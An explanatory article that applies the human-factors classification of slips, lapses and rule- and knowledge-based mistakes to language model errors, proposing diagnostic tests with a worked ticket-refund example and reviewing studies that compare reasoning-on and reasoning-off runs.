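# Classifying language model errors with and without externalized reasoning

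## Slips, mistakes and externalized reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that writes text a small piece at a time, using statistical patterns in the enormous body of writing it was trained on. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model can answer a question immediately, or it can write out intermediate steps first, which is called externalized reasoning. Many models can also call a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, partway through. Models give wrong answers in all of these cases, and there is no reason to assume that the answers are wrong in the same way.

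Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines and procedures, has for decades classified errors by where the person's thinking or acting went wrong. A person may carry out a good plan incorrectly, apply a familiar rule to a case it does not fit, or reason badly from scratch when no rule fits. One of the field's leading schemes grew out of work by the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason and the Danish control engineer Jens Rasmussen. Newer questions are whether this scheme also fits the errors of language models, and whether writing out steps changes some kinds of error more than others.

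### Slips and lapses

A slip is an error in carrying out a correct plan. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined it as doing something one did not intend to do. He went through roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and many of his examples are domestic. One person puts the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup, and another throws a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which is in another room. A third, who has recently played cards, counts photocopies up to ten and continues with jack, queen and king.

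Norman explained these slips with schemas, organized units of memory that can direct an action. An intention is the topmost schema, and it activates lower ones for the parts of the job. A lower schema takes effect when it is active enough and the situation matches its trigger conditions well enough. The more active the schema, the less close the match has to be. A skilled driver therefore only has to decide to go home, and lower schemas control the braking and turning. The route to the fish store is nearly the same as the route home, so memory stores it as a deviation from that better-learned route. If the driver means to stop at the store but the schema for the turn-off is not active enough at the junction, the driver misses the turn and goes home.

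Norman calls it a capture error when a strong habit takes over like this. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, put such errors at about 40 percent of all absent-minded slips. One of them killed six people in Wales in 1982, when a bus driver tried to take a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove in a single-decker.

Other slips begin elsewhere in the sequence. A person can misread the situation and then act correctly for the situation as they understand it, as when somebody types a command while a text editor is in text-entry mode. A person can also perform the right parts of an action in the wrong order, as in a spoonerism. Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, calls the distinctions between Reason's varieties of slip fuzzy, and most of Norman's examples would fit under two headings.

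A lapse is the variant in which a step or condition is forgotten. For example, someone means to post a letter and later finds it still on the hall table.

### Rules, and what happens when they run out

Norman deliberately left bad goals, bad decisions and bad problem solving out of his account. Reason calls these errors mistakes, meaning that the person does what he or she meant to do, but the plan was wrong. Reason borrowed from Rasmussen to divide mistakes into types.

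Rasmussen's idea goes back to a study of experienced electricians hunting for faults, which he published with Jensen in 1974. Panko (2008) recounts in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* that much of the time the electricians used practiced skills, such as handling a voltmeter. When that was not enough, they applied rules they had learned on the job, such as checking first that the device had power. They drew on their knowledge of the device and of electronics in general only when no rule applied. In 1983, Rasmussen named these three levels of behavior skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based.

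Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, describe how the levels interact. Perception first turns raw signals into features. In rule-based behavior, a feature can serve as a sign, which the person recognizes as a familiar situation and responds to with a stored action. In knowledge-based behavior, it can serve as a symbol, which the person must interpret using a mental model of the system, compare with a goal and turn into a plan. The person then carries out this plan through rules and skills, like any other plan.

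Reason's Generic Error-Modelling System (1990) joins the two lines of work. It places slips and lapses at the skill level and splits mistakes between the rule level and the knowledge level. According to SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an entry in an online encyclopedia of aviation safety, a person who recognizes that a situation is unfamiliar first tries memorized rules (the rule level) and starts reasoning from scratch (the knowledge level) only after seeing that none fits.

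Reason's *Human Error* (1990) divides rule-based mistakes into two kinds. A person can misapply a good rule, as when a family doctor sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic, diagnoses flu and misses meningitis. A person can also apply a bad rule. A technician rewiring a signal box before the Clapham rail disaster habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. "Rule misapplication" is a convenient name for both. Reason's 2008 chapter, from which these examples come, adds failing to apply a good rule, such as a standard procedure, but notes that this can be an error or a violation.

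A knowledge-based mistake is an error made while working out an unfamiliar problem that no ready rule covers. In SKYbrary's example of a mistake, which fits this definition, a driver stuck in unexplained traffic devises another route to the office, but road works, which may also have caused the jam, have closed that route. The driver carried out the plan correctly, but the plan rested on a poor model of the city's traffic.

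The name "knowledge-based mistake" is misleading because it suggests that the person lacked a piece of knowledge. Reason himself does not always avoid this confusion. His medical example is a junior doctor who fails to reduce a drug dose because they do not realize that kidney patients need less. That looks more like a missing-fact error, in which the person does not know a fact or cannot retrieve it. A person can reason badly about a new problem despite having every relevant fact, or lack a fact needed for a routine one. The overlap may do little harm for people, but it matters much more for language models, which can look facts up or fail to.

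Violations are a separate category. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, quotes Reason's definition of a violation as a deliberate deviation from safe operating procedures. *Reducing number entry errors* illustrates the difference with an expenses claim. The spreadsheet might look identical whether an employee enters a false figure to get more money (a violation), accurately copies figures from the wrong receipts (a mistake), or has the right receipt but hits the wrong key (a slip).

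### Why anyone bothered to sort them

The practical argument for the scheme is that each type of error has its own typical cause, remedy and chance of being noticed. Slips tend to happen to skilled people doing routine work, when distraction or worry draws their attention away at a point where the routine needs to change. Better feedback helps, as does equipment that blocks the wrong action or lets the user undo it, but teaching the procedure again does not, since they already know it. When a rule is misapplied, either the rule needs correcting or the person needs to see the sign that makes the case an exception. Knowledge-based mistakes come from the limits of conscious thought, such as a small working memory and a tendency to favor evidence that confirms the first idea, and the remedy is often to involve another person.

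The scheme makes its firmest predictions about how easily people detect their errors. Norman pointed out that catching a slip requires some monitor that compares what the person expected with what happened. A fumbled action usually has a visibly surprising result. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no such result, and if the person has also forgotten the intention, there is little left to compare. Mistakes are hard to detect for a different reason, which is that events go as the person planned, at least for a while. In his 1990 table, Reason accordingly described the detection of skill-based errors as usually fairly rapid and effective, and that of rule-based and knowledge-based errors as difficult and often possible only with outside help.

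There is less evidence for this than the scheme's reputation suggests. Much of it comes from two laboratory studies in which people thought aloud. Allwood (1984) had sixteen people solve two statistics problems, and they made 327 errors. Alexander treats Allwood's "execution errors" as slips, his "solution method errors" as rule-based and his "higher-level mathematical errors" as knowledge-based. Execution errors made up 62 percent of the total, solution-method errors 21 percent, skipped steps 9 percent and higher-level errors 5 percent. Rizzo and colleagues (1987) had sixteen people look things up in a database over several sessions, under two conditions. The participants made 1,277 errors and caught 1,097 of them.

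SKYbrary gives its own averages, with 61 percent of errors at the skill level, 27 percent at the rule level and 11 percent at the knowledge level. It relies on Reason's 1990 book for its definitions but doesn't cite a source for these figures. The table shows the share of each type of error that the people who made the errors didn't notice. Allwood's entry is a range where Panko and Alexander report his results slightly differently.

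| Type of error | Allwood | Rizzo and colleagues, first condition | Rizzo and colleagues, second condition | SKYbrary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 13–17% | 16% | 5% | 14% |
| Skipped steps (lapses) | 100% | included in slips | included in slips | included in slips |
| Rule-based mistakes | 48–52% | 14% | 6% | 27% |
| Knowledge-based mistakes | 75% | 18% | 32% | 30% |

Allwood's results fit Reason's prediction well. Those of Rizzo and colleagues fit it only in part, since their participants caught rule-based mistakes about as often as slips. They mostly recognized slips immediately, but tended to find knowledge-based mistakes by noticing that a result looked odd. People also don't always correct the errors they notice. According to SKYbrary, they detect and correct about 70 percent of skill-based errors, 50 percent of rule-based ones and only 25 percent of knowledge-based ones.

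Outside the laboratory, self-detection can fail completely. In a hospital study that Alexander summarizes, Barker (1962) observed nine nurses make 93 medication errors, more than a third of them omissions, and the nurses noticed none of them. A wrong dose gives no immediate feedback, and there was no built-in cross-check. The percentages in the table therefore reflect the particular tasks at least as much as the types of error, so they are not a reliable guide to a new setting, let alone a new kind of reasoner.

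Counting errors also requires caution because the errors left in finished work don't represent all the errors made while producing it. In Panko's account of Allwood's data, execution errors were about 60 percent of all errors made but only 29 percent of those left at the end, because the participants had fixed most of them. The share of skipped steps rose from 9 percent to 29 percent. Alexander found the same effect in pilots' incident reports, which contain many lapses and mistakes but relatively few slips, apparently because pilots correct their slips before they lead to anything worth reporting.

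Error counts also depend on how many opportunities there are for each type of error. Skill-based errors are the most numerous because people do vastly more routine things than novel ones, but knowledge-based work is by far the most error-prone per attempt. *Skills, rules and knowledge in aircraft maintenance*, which examined 99 errors reported by 72 mechanics, likewise attributes the large number of skill-based errors in accident records to the many chances to make them at work. A raw tally of error types, for people or for models, therefore reveals little without the number of opportunities for each type.

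### Why errors take familiar forms

Reason held that nearly all errors occur when something needed for the correct response is missing, such as attention, a memory, a piece of knowledge or a clear signal. He called this condition under-specification. The mind then falls back on a response that resembles what the situation calls for and has come up often before. His lecture slides for the RAeS Human Factors Group call these two ways of searching memory similarity-matching and frequency-gambling, and add a third, conscious inference, which is slow and effortful.

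A children's game illustrates the default. The questioner asks a series of questions with rhyming answers, such as which tree acorns come from (oak), what noise a frog makes (croak) and what to call a funny story (joke), and then asks for the name of the white of an egg. Most people say "yolk", even though they know what a yolk is. The rhymes have primed the sound, and "yolk" is strongly associated with "egg". Both correct answers are unusual, because "the white" is already in the question and "albumen" is a rare word.

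The same default produces the doctor's flu diagnosis, at a higher level and with worse consequences. Fever during an epidemic looks like flu and usually is. Freed and Remington's *A conceptual framework for predicting error in complex human-machine environments* describes a similar model of habit capture, built at NASA. When the simulated operator fails to retrieve relevant information, it relies on an implicit default assumption, and it errs if that assumption is false. The Welsh bus driver, for example, assumed that the bus he was driving was the same height as his usual one.

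Defaulting usually works, which is why people keep doing it, but it also makes many errors predictable. Reason called these errors "strong-but-wrong" and applied the label to both slips and rule-based mistakes, while he described the forms of knowledge-based mistakes as variable. He thought people rely on quick, automatic processing even when a problem requires slow, sequential work, because slow work is a strain. This suggests a comparison with language models whose externalized reasoning can be turned on or off.

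### What a model does when it answers, reasons or calls a tool

Before this literature covered language models, van Paassen and colleagues applied Rasmussen's levels to MCAS, the system on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. MCAS originally activated when the reading for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes, the angle reading was false. A person watching it would have seen it indicate a stall throughout a normal take-off and climb, and would have concluded that the sensor had failed. MCAS could not draw that conclusion, and van Paassen and colleagues judged that automation in general had nothing corresponding to the knowledge level. They were writing about autopilots and self-driving cars. A language model that works through a new problem in writing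 might be operating at that level, although critics object that the human categories presuppose intentions a model may not have.

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run performs the same fixed series of calculations, so a hard token gets roughly as much computation as an easy one.

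Suppose a user asks for 347 × 86 and wants only the number. The model must write the first digit of the answer before it has written any partial products, so any intermediate work for that digit has to happen within a forward pass. With externalized reasoning, the model can write that 347 × 80 is 27,760, that 347 × 6 is 2,082, and that the sum is 29,842. Each line becomes part of the input for the next. A direct answer *a* to a question *q* comes from the distribution p(*a* | *q*), whereas a reasoning model first draws a set of steps *r* from p(*r* | *q*) and then draws its answer from p(*a* | *q*, *r*). Good steps can make the right answer far more probable, but a wrong partial product will usually make the sum wrong.

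Users can often get such steps just by asking for them, a technique that researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. Developers also train models to write at length before answering, typically by rewarding correct final answers to problems that software can check, and many offer the result as a reasoning mode with an on-off switch or a choice of effort levels. This makes a clean experiment possible. Researchers can put the same question to the same model twice, in a reasoning-off run and a reasoning-on run, and compare the errors. No human psychologist can switch off a participant's deliberation so neatly. (The model in the reasoning-off run is still computing something, of course. It just does not write it down.)

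In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as 347*86 for a calculator. Software outside the model runs the request and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. The calculator does the arithmetic, but the model still has to choose what to calculate. Similarly, a search engine can supply a fact the model lacks, but only if the model searches for it and uses the result correctly. Since a model can call tools with or without writing out its reasoning, tool use and written reasoning need separate comparisons.

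A model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer, appeals to anyone who wants to classify errors. Panko doubts that anyone can tell a rule-based error from a knowledge-based one by looking at a finished spreadsheet, and the same doubt applies to a wrong answer shown without reasoning. Rasmussen and Jensen, Allwood, and Rizzo and colleagues all avoided this problem by following people's thinking while they worked. A reasoning trace looks like a think-aloud record that is available for every question without extra work. Its faithfulness, the researchers' term for how far it reflects what actually produced the answer, is a separate question.

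The human scheme gives some reason to expect externalized reasoning to affect each type of error differently. Writing down partial results should prevent some slips, though each extra line is another chance to miscopy a number or drop a condition. Writing might reveal the detail that makes a familiar rule inapplicable, or it might only produce a longer and tidier application of the wrong rule. Unfamiliar problems seem to need the slow, sequential work that a trace allows. Writing more steps should not supply a missing fact unless the model can derive it from something else or fetch it with a tool. If these expectations are roughly right, comparing a single accuracy score with reasoning on to another with reasoning off would hide most of what had changed.

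## Turning the human categories into tests for a model

Suppose a theater refunds 75 percent of the ticket price, and a model tells a customer to expect £62 back for an £84 ticket instead of £63. The model may have planned the calculation correctly and written the last digit wrong, which would be a slip. It may have lacked the theater's rate and guessed 74 percent, which gives £62.16. Or it may have first deducted a £1 booking fee, as another theater does, and taken 75 percent of £83, which gives £62.25. With refunds rounded to the nearest pound, the customer sees £62 in all three cases.

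The human categories depend on what the person intended and how familiar the problem was, and neither can be inferred from a wrong answer. This is why Panko has doubts about sorting the errors in finished spreadsheets. He notes that programmers distinguish a fault, or what is wrong in the program, from an error, the human action that put it there. The £62 is a fault, and hearing a person think aloud can reveal the error behind it. But as Panko (2008) argues in *Thinking is Bad*, a person without much experience will not have the rules one looks for when applying the scheme. A model's experience is hard to judge, because its training text may contain thousands of worked refunds and hardly any examples of some other job, and outsiders can seldom inspect that text.

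A tester can put the same question to a model twenty times in separate conversations, so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. People would not put up with this, as Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. The tester can also change one detail of the question at a time to find which change makes the error go away, without having to determine what the model intended. These tests need only the answers, so they work with or without a reasoning trace.

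### Five tests

The easiest test is to ask the model only for the fact it needed, in this case what share of the price the theater refunds and on which tickets. If the model answers correctly every time, the original error was probably not a missing-fact error.

Linguists separate competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, which is what the speaker says on a given occasion. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) suggests a similar distinction for models. It compares two ways of measuring what six models had learned about English. The first reads the model's probabilities directly, for example to check whether "are" is more likely than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and the second asks the model in words what should come next. The direct measurement generally did as well or better, and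 the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned something, because its probabilities may show that it has.

Next, the tester supplies the fact and retries the original question. A missing-fact error should disappear, while slips and misapplied rules should mostly remain. In practice, this test separates them poorly. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) collected the wrong answers of three Korean models on Korean exam and culture questions and had another model sort them by cause. It then gave two of the models the relevant knowledge on 702 of the questions. This corrected 91 and 85 percent of the errors in which the model had recalled a fact wrongly, and 76 and 79 percent of those in which it had stated the right rule but misjudged whether the rule applied. Putting a fact in the question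 can fill a gap in the model's knowledge, but it can also make the model use knowledge it already had. It is therefore safer to diagnose a missing fact only if the model fails when asked for the fact alone and answers the original question correctly once given the fact.

Repeating the same question many times shows how the errors are distributed. A slip should appear in a few runs among mostly right answers, while a misapplied rule should produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. A model without the fact has to guess, and its guesses should differ. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although it was asked to answer only if it knew.

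Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, classified a model's errors by how its answers varied when it was asked the same question repeatedly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and recorded the number of different answers, the frequency of the right answer, and the frequency of the most common wrong one. If the same wrong answer appeared in at least half the runs, the model was "consistently incorrect". More than ten different answers counted as "many answers", and right and wrong answers at similar rates counted as "two competing". The full set of labels covered 96 percent of the errors of one small model, Mistral-7b-instruct.

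More runs make a test less likely to miss an occasional error. An error that occurs in 15 percent of runs has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in five runs (0.85⁵), but only a 4 percent chance of not appearing in twenty.

The fourth test is for misapplied rules. Most familiar rules hold only under some condition, so the tester changes only that condition and checks whether the answer changes. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Someone wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which is the usual advice for 50 meters, but the car has to be there. If the tester replaces the car wash with a café, walking becomes the right answer. A model that recommends walking both times is responding to the distance and ignoring the purpose of the trip.

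*Aegis* (2025), a study of how models fail when they act as agents, describes a similar failure with airline bookings. The airline restricted changes to a reservation based on time of purchase, cabin and customer membership. The model applied these rules correctly in isolation but had more trouble when the task contained extra information. *Aegis* calls these failures "domain rule violations", but they are violations in the human-factors sense only if the model broke the rules deliberately.

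In the last test, the tester writes a problem that includes every fact needed to solve it but that no stated or standard rule covers. The error is a knowledge-based mistake if the model fails this problem, handles the routine versions, and succeeds once the tester adds a ready-made formula. This test is the hardest to build because the tester can't be certain that a problem is new to the model, though inventing rules and institutions for it helps.

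### What "knowledge error" usually means

Many classifications of model errors use "knowledge" in a sense that has little to do with Rasmussen's. *KLEAR* defines a "knowledge failure" as the model recalling a fact wrongly, attaching it to the wrong person or thing, or never bringing up the rule it needs. By that definition, 3,422 of the 5,808 wrong answers that Kim, Kang and colleagues collected from existing benchmarks were knowledge failures. Most of these failures involved a wrong fact or number, and hardly any correspond to reasoning without a rule.

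Other schemes put missing knowledge and misapplied rules in the same category. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) has a "conceptual" category for errors in which a model either lacks a fact, formula or principle or misuses one. Its example, using the formula for a circle's area to find the circumference, is a rule misapplication.

A search engine can supply the theater's terms, but not their implications for an unusual booking. Anyone who copies the "knowledge" column from a published table into Rasmussen's scheme will confuse missing information with faulty reasoning about it.

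### A ticket refund in twenty runs

An example with invented results shows how the tests combine. A theater refunds 75 percent of a ticket's price, but nothing for a sale ticket. Four hypothetical models each have a different weakness. A leading model today would rarely get such easy sums wrong, but simple sums make the logic easy to check.

Model A gets a question about a full-price £84 ticket, with the terms in the prompt, and should answer £63. Model B gets the same terms with a question about an £84 sale ticket, and should refuse a refund. Model C gets the question about the full-price ticket with the theater's name, but not its terms.

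Model D has to calculate the refund for a customer who bought four £84 tickets on a group offer for £240 and wants to return two. The terms contain no formula for group offers, only the aim that the customer should end up paying full price for the tickets they keep. Two full-price tickets cost £168, so the refund should be £240 − £168 = £72.

The table shows the number of right answers in 20 runs of each test.

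| Test | A: full-price ticket | B: sale ticket | C: terms missing | D: group offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the fact alone | 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Supply the fact and retry | 18 | 11 | 20 | 6 |
| Repeat the question unchanged | 17 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Change the condition | 20 | 20 | – | 19 |
| Remove any ready rule | 16 | 15 | – | 5 (same question) |

Model A answers £62 in three runs and £63 in the other seventeen. It can state the terms, and restating them next to the question raises the number of £63 answers only from 17 to 18, which is well within chance. When the ticket is changed to a sale ticket, the model answers every time that no refund is due. It has the right method and usually applies it, so the £62 answers are slips.

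Model B refunds £63 on the sale ticket in 17 runs, even though it states the exception correctly whenever the tester asks for it alone. When the tester changes the ticket to a full-price one, the model still answers £63, which is then correct. It scores perfectly on full-price tickets because it applies the same rule to nearly everything, so its error on the sale ticket is a rule misapplication. Restating the exception raises the number of correct answers from 3 to 11, so a tester who ran only that test might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the information about the exception.

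The difference between A and B affects the remedy. Taking the most common answer from several runs would nearly always correct A, but it would make B's wrong answer almost certain.

Without the refund terms, Model C guesses. It refunds the full £84 in some runs and £67.20 (80 percent) or £42 (half) in others, and it gives the correct £63 twice by chance. When given the terms, it is right every time. Changing the condition would reveal little, because the prompt contains no exception for the model to apply.

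Model D can repeat every term but gives the right answer in only five of 20 runs. In six runs it refunds £120, half of what the customer paid. In five it works out £72 and then takes 75 percent of it, which gives £54. In four it refunds £126, which is 75 percent of two full-price tickets. It does well on two ordinary full-price tickets, and it gets all 20 runs right if the tester adds a formula (the amount paid minus the full price of the tickets kept). This pattern fits a knowledge-based mistake. But the £126 answers look more like a familiar rule applied in the wrong place, and how to classify the £54 answers is debatable. Because the same question can produce several types of error, it makes more sense to label each recurring wrong answer than to label the question.

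### Stable slips and unstable mistakes

Some slips are frequent, so frequency alone can't separate slips from mistakes. Suppose a model has handled thirty refunds at 75 percent in one long conversation when a message lowers the rate to 70 percent for the next customer. When asked how it will calculate the refund, the model says it will multiply the price by 0.70. But in 18 of 20 runs it then writes £63, the refund at the old rate, instead of £58.80. The plan was right, but a strong habit displaced it, as happened to Norman's driver who forgot to stop at the fish store.

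A tester who checks only whether the error repeats can't distinguish this capture error from Model B's misapplied rule. To tell them apart, the tester can ask for the plan separately and repeat the question in a fresh conversation without the thirty earlier refunds. The boundary is still blurred, because a shorter conversation also makes an exception easier to notice. The label matters little, however, since Reason's term "strong-but-wrong" covers both errors and the remedy for both is to interrupt the habit.

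Mistakes can also vary from run to run, as Model D's did. How much they vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives the right digit a probability of 85 percent and a wrong one 15 percent, the wrong digit appears in about 3 runs out of 20 at a temperature of 1, and in about 3 runs out of 100 at 0.5. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the wrong digit never appears. But if the wrong digit has a probability of 55 percent, it appears in every run at zero. Error counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers report the temperature.

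### Errors about facts the model has

The distinction between lacking a fact and failing to use it has been tested most carefully. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small open models each question from two trivia sets six times. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and as missing if it was never right, and they excluded facts with mixed results.

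They then put the known questions in different settings. The mildest was an instruction to be entirely factual and precise, with one worked example. The harshest put three questions with wrong answers before the real one. Across the settings, the models got 4 to 24 percent of the known questions wrong. Even the mildest setting changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer about the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

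To reduce these errors, Simhi and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to be factual and precise regardless of any issues in the text. This fixed 9 to 51 percent of the errors about known facts, but only about 1 to 3 percent of the missing-fact errors. Part of this gap comes from how the questions were selected, since the known questions are by definition ones that each model can answer under some wording. Oddly, the added sentence nearly repeats the instruction under which the mildest errors arose, so perhaps almost any change of wording would have fixed some of them.

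The models also made errors on largely different facts that they knew. For any two models, shared errors made up 10 to 36 percent of all the errors that either made on facts both knew. Testers therefore have to diagnose each model separately.

Orgad and colleagues found that even a stable wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the right one. They trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct, then used it to choose among the model's 30 answers to each question. On trivia questions where Mistral-7b-instruct mostly gave a wrong answer, or alternated between a right and a wrong one, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases. The model's internal activity contained information separating right answers from wrong ones that its usual output did not reflect.

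*HACK* (2025) later refined the distinction by adding the model's certainty as a second dimension, because a model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it has the relevant knowledge. Hu and colleagues extended the comparison to much stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote 2,925 descriptions, each of which fit two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and asked the models to choose between the two names. They also asked separately about that fact for each scientist.

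Depending on the model and its settings, 36 to 80 percent of the wrong choices came when the model had answered both separate questions correctly, and at most 5.5 percent came when it had answered both incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 percent, but fell to at most 3.4 percent when the prompt included the two scientists' profiles. As with Model B, supplying the facts fixed many errors that a lack of facts had not caused.

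Hu and colleagues also found that a preference for famous names did not explain the errors, since every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. They suspect more specific associations, such as the one between a person and a prize. Testers who assume they know which habit caused an error may therefore be wrong.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) extended the search for hidden knowledge in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They put each question to two small models in up to 30 rewordings, with several instructions and temperature settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a "semantic illusion". If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a "confabulation". About ten rewordings gave nearly the same labels as all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of around 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance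 level). More rewordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on how many of these answers the model could not produce under any wording.

This rule is weak because it requires only one success. Model C reached £63 twice by guessing, so the rule would count the fact it lacked as knowledge it could reach. Lucky guesses are rarer on open trivia questions than on questions about refund rates, but a tester should require more than one success when a question has few possible answers.

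None of these studies isolates the knowledge-based category, though *KLEAR* comes closest. Kim, Kang and colleagues wrote sets of questions that require the same knowledge but make it progressively harder to apply. The easiest version states the rule's condition outright, the next requires the model to judge whether the condition holds, and the hardest requires it to choose between competing rules. Across 30 matched sets, application errors rose from 37 to 60 to 77 percent of the three Korean models' errors. But even the hardest questions can be answered by applying a rule, so the experiment measures how well models choose and apply rules rather than how they reason without one.

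### Whether the labels need human causes

Some critics doubt that a scheme for classifying human errors can fit a model. Schneier and Sanders argue that human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and usually come with some awareness of ignorance, whereas a language model's mistakes are spread much more evenly across topics and the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. *Architectures of Error* (Chacón Sartori, 2025) makes a related argument about computer code. A programmer's errors come from limits on memory, attention and reasoning, while a model's come from statistical patterns in its training data, and Chacón Sartori considers any resemblance between them superficial. If somebody corrupted the training data by replacing a command in one programming language with its counterpart from another, the model would keep producing the wrong command. On this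 view, calling a model's error a "slip" wrongly implies that the model intended something else.

The claim about patterns can be checked, and it looks weaker than it did in early 2025. On the existing Korean benchmarks, the three models' average accuracy fell from 88.5 percent on questions that stated the rule's condition to 60 percent on questions where rules competed. The two sets of questions also differed in the knowledge they required, but the errors were clearly not random. Models' confidence depends a good deal on their instructions. When Kim, Gal and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to admit uncertainty, confabulations fell from 36 to 4 percent of errors, and the share with an expression of doubt rose from 2 to 32 percent. Schneier and Sanders concede that some of the weirdness is human-like. Survey respondents, for example, are also sensitive to a question's wording.

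The claim about causes is harder to answer and probably right, since a model does not get tired or have family worries. But a classification can be useful without describing the causes correctly. Panko asks whether the categories differ in how often the errors occur, how easily people detect them or what prevents them, and says that distinctions need justification if they don't change what people do. By this standard, calling Model A's error a slip means predicting that a calculator or a few repeat runs will fix it. Calling Model C's error a missing fact means predicting that giving the model the theater's terms will fix it, and that a calculator or repeat runs won't. Neither prediction requires the model to have intentions.

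The evidence that such labels predict which remedies will work is encouraging but uneven. Kim, Gal and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers. The seven that relied on signs of uncertainty corrected about 30 percent of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4 percent of the confabulations. The methods had no access to the rewordings used to assign the labels, so the difference does not simply follow from the definitions. Methods that used outside knowledge corrected more of the confabulations, about 20 percent, though they too did better on semantic illusions. In *KLEAR*, by contrast, supplying knowledge helped almost as much with misjudged rules as with misremembered facts, so labeling an error as one or the other is of little use in deciding whether to supply knowledge.

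The objection about causes still limits how far the human research applies to models. People make slips when they are distracted, but that is no reason to expect remedies for distraction to work on a model. Reason's prediction that slips are easier to catch than mistakes has the same problem, because it relies on a person noticing that an action had a surprising result. A model that writes only "£62" and stops has no later step in which to detect a surprising result.

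## Comparing the same questions with reasoning on and off

A model that writes out its reasoning can notice in a later step that £62 looks wrong, but it also has more steps in which to make a mistake. To measure both effects, researchers have to compare runs with reasoning on and off question by question. Ideally the runs would differ in no other way, but in practice they always do, and the other differences depend on how the researchers turn reasoning off.

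### Three ways to turn reasoning off

The simplest way to make this comparison is to use a model's built-in reasoning switch. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, turning reasoning off only puts an empty thinking section before the answer, as Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Entertain, then Cancel*. This is the cleanest of the three designs because the model and the wording of the question stay the same.

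The weakness of this comparison is that models keep writing out reasoning steps with reasoning off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, gave three Qwen3 models mathematics and science questions with reasoning off. Another model read the outputs and found reasoning outside the thinking section in 92 to 100 percent of them, depending on the Qwen3 model and the question set. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B averaged about 4,060 tokens per answer with reasoning off and 11,390 with it on, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning rather than between reasoning and none. The one prompt that Wang and colleagues print also asks the model to "reason step by step", which probably encouraged it to write out steps.

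As a check, *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) applied a similar test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no reasoning mode, and the judge consistently found no reasoning. But the model averaged 703 tokens per answer on one mathematics set, far more than it takes to state a number. The judge was probably detecting second thoughts ("wait", "hmm") rather than intermediate steps. Researchers who want a true reasoning-off run should therefore check the length of the outputs as well as the setting.

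Researchers can also turn reasoning on and off with two different prompts. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 preprint that later appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings (2026), Yang, Gao and Wu used one prompt that told models to output exactly one letter and no explanation, and another that asked for a long cycle of analysis, reflection and revision, followed by a solution. This method works on nearly any model, and a single letter leaves no room for stray reasoning steps. However, the prompts differ in much more than whether they allow reasoning, and the answers were also graded differently. Yang and colleagues compared the single letters directly with the answer key but had another model find the final answer in the longer texts, so any mistake by that model would look like an effect of reasoning.

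The third option is to compare two separately trained models, one that reasons and one that doesn't. Wang and colleagues found that this can produce a much larger gap than turning reasoning on and off in a single model. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: one on worked reasoning, one on direct answers, and one on a mixture of the two, with a switch for reasoning. On MATH500, the version with the switch scored 77.4 percent with reasoning off and 86.1 percent with it on, a gain of about 9 points. The direct-answer version scored 53.1 percent and the reasoning version scored 86.7 percent, a gap of about 34 points.

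The 9-point figure probably understates the effect of reasoning, because the model with the switch still wrote almost 3,000 tokens per answer in its off mode. The direct-answer version wrote only 430, but it had never trained on the worked reasoning, so the 34-point figure also includes whatever mathematics the other version learned from that training. Comparing two separate models also can't show that reasoning corrected a particular error, because one model made the error and a different one got the question right.

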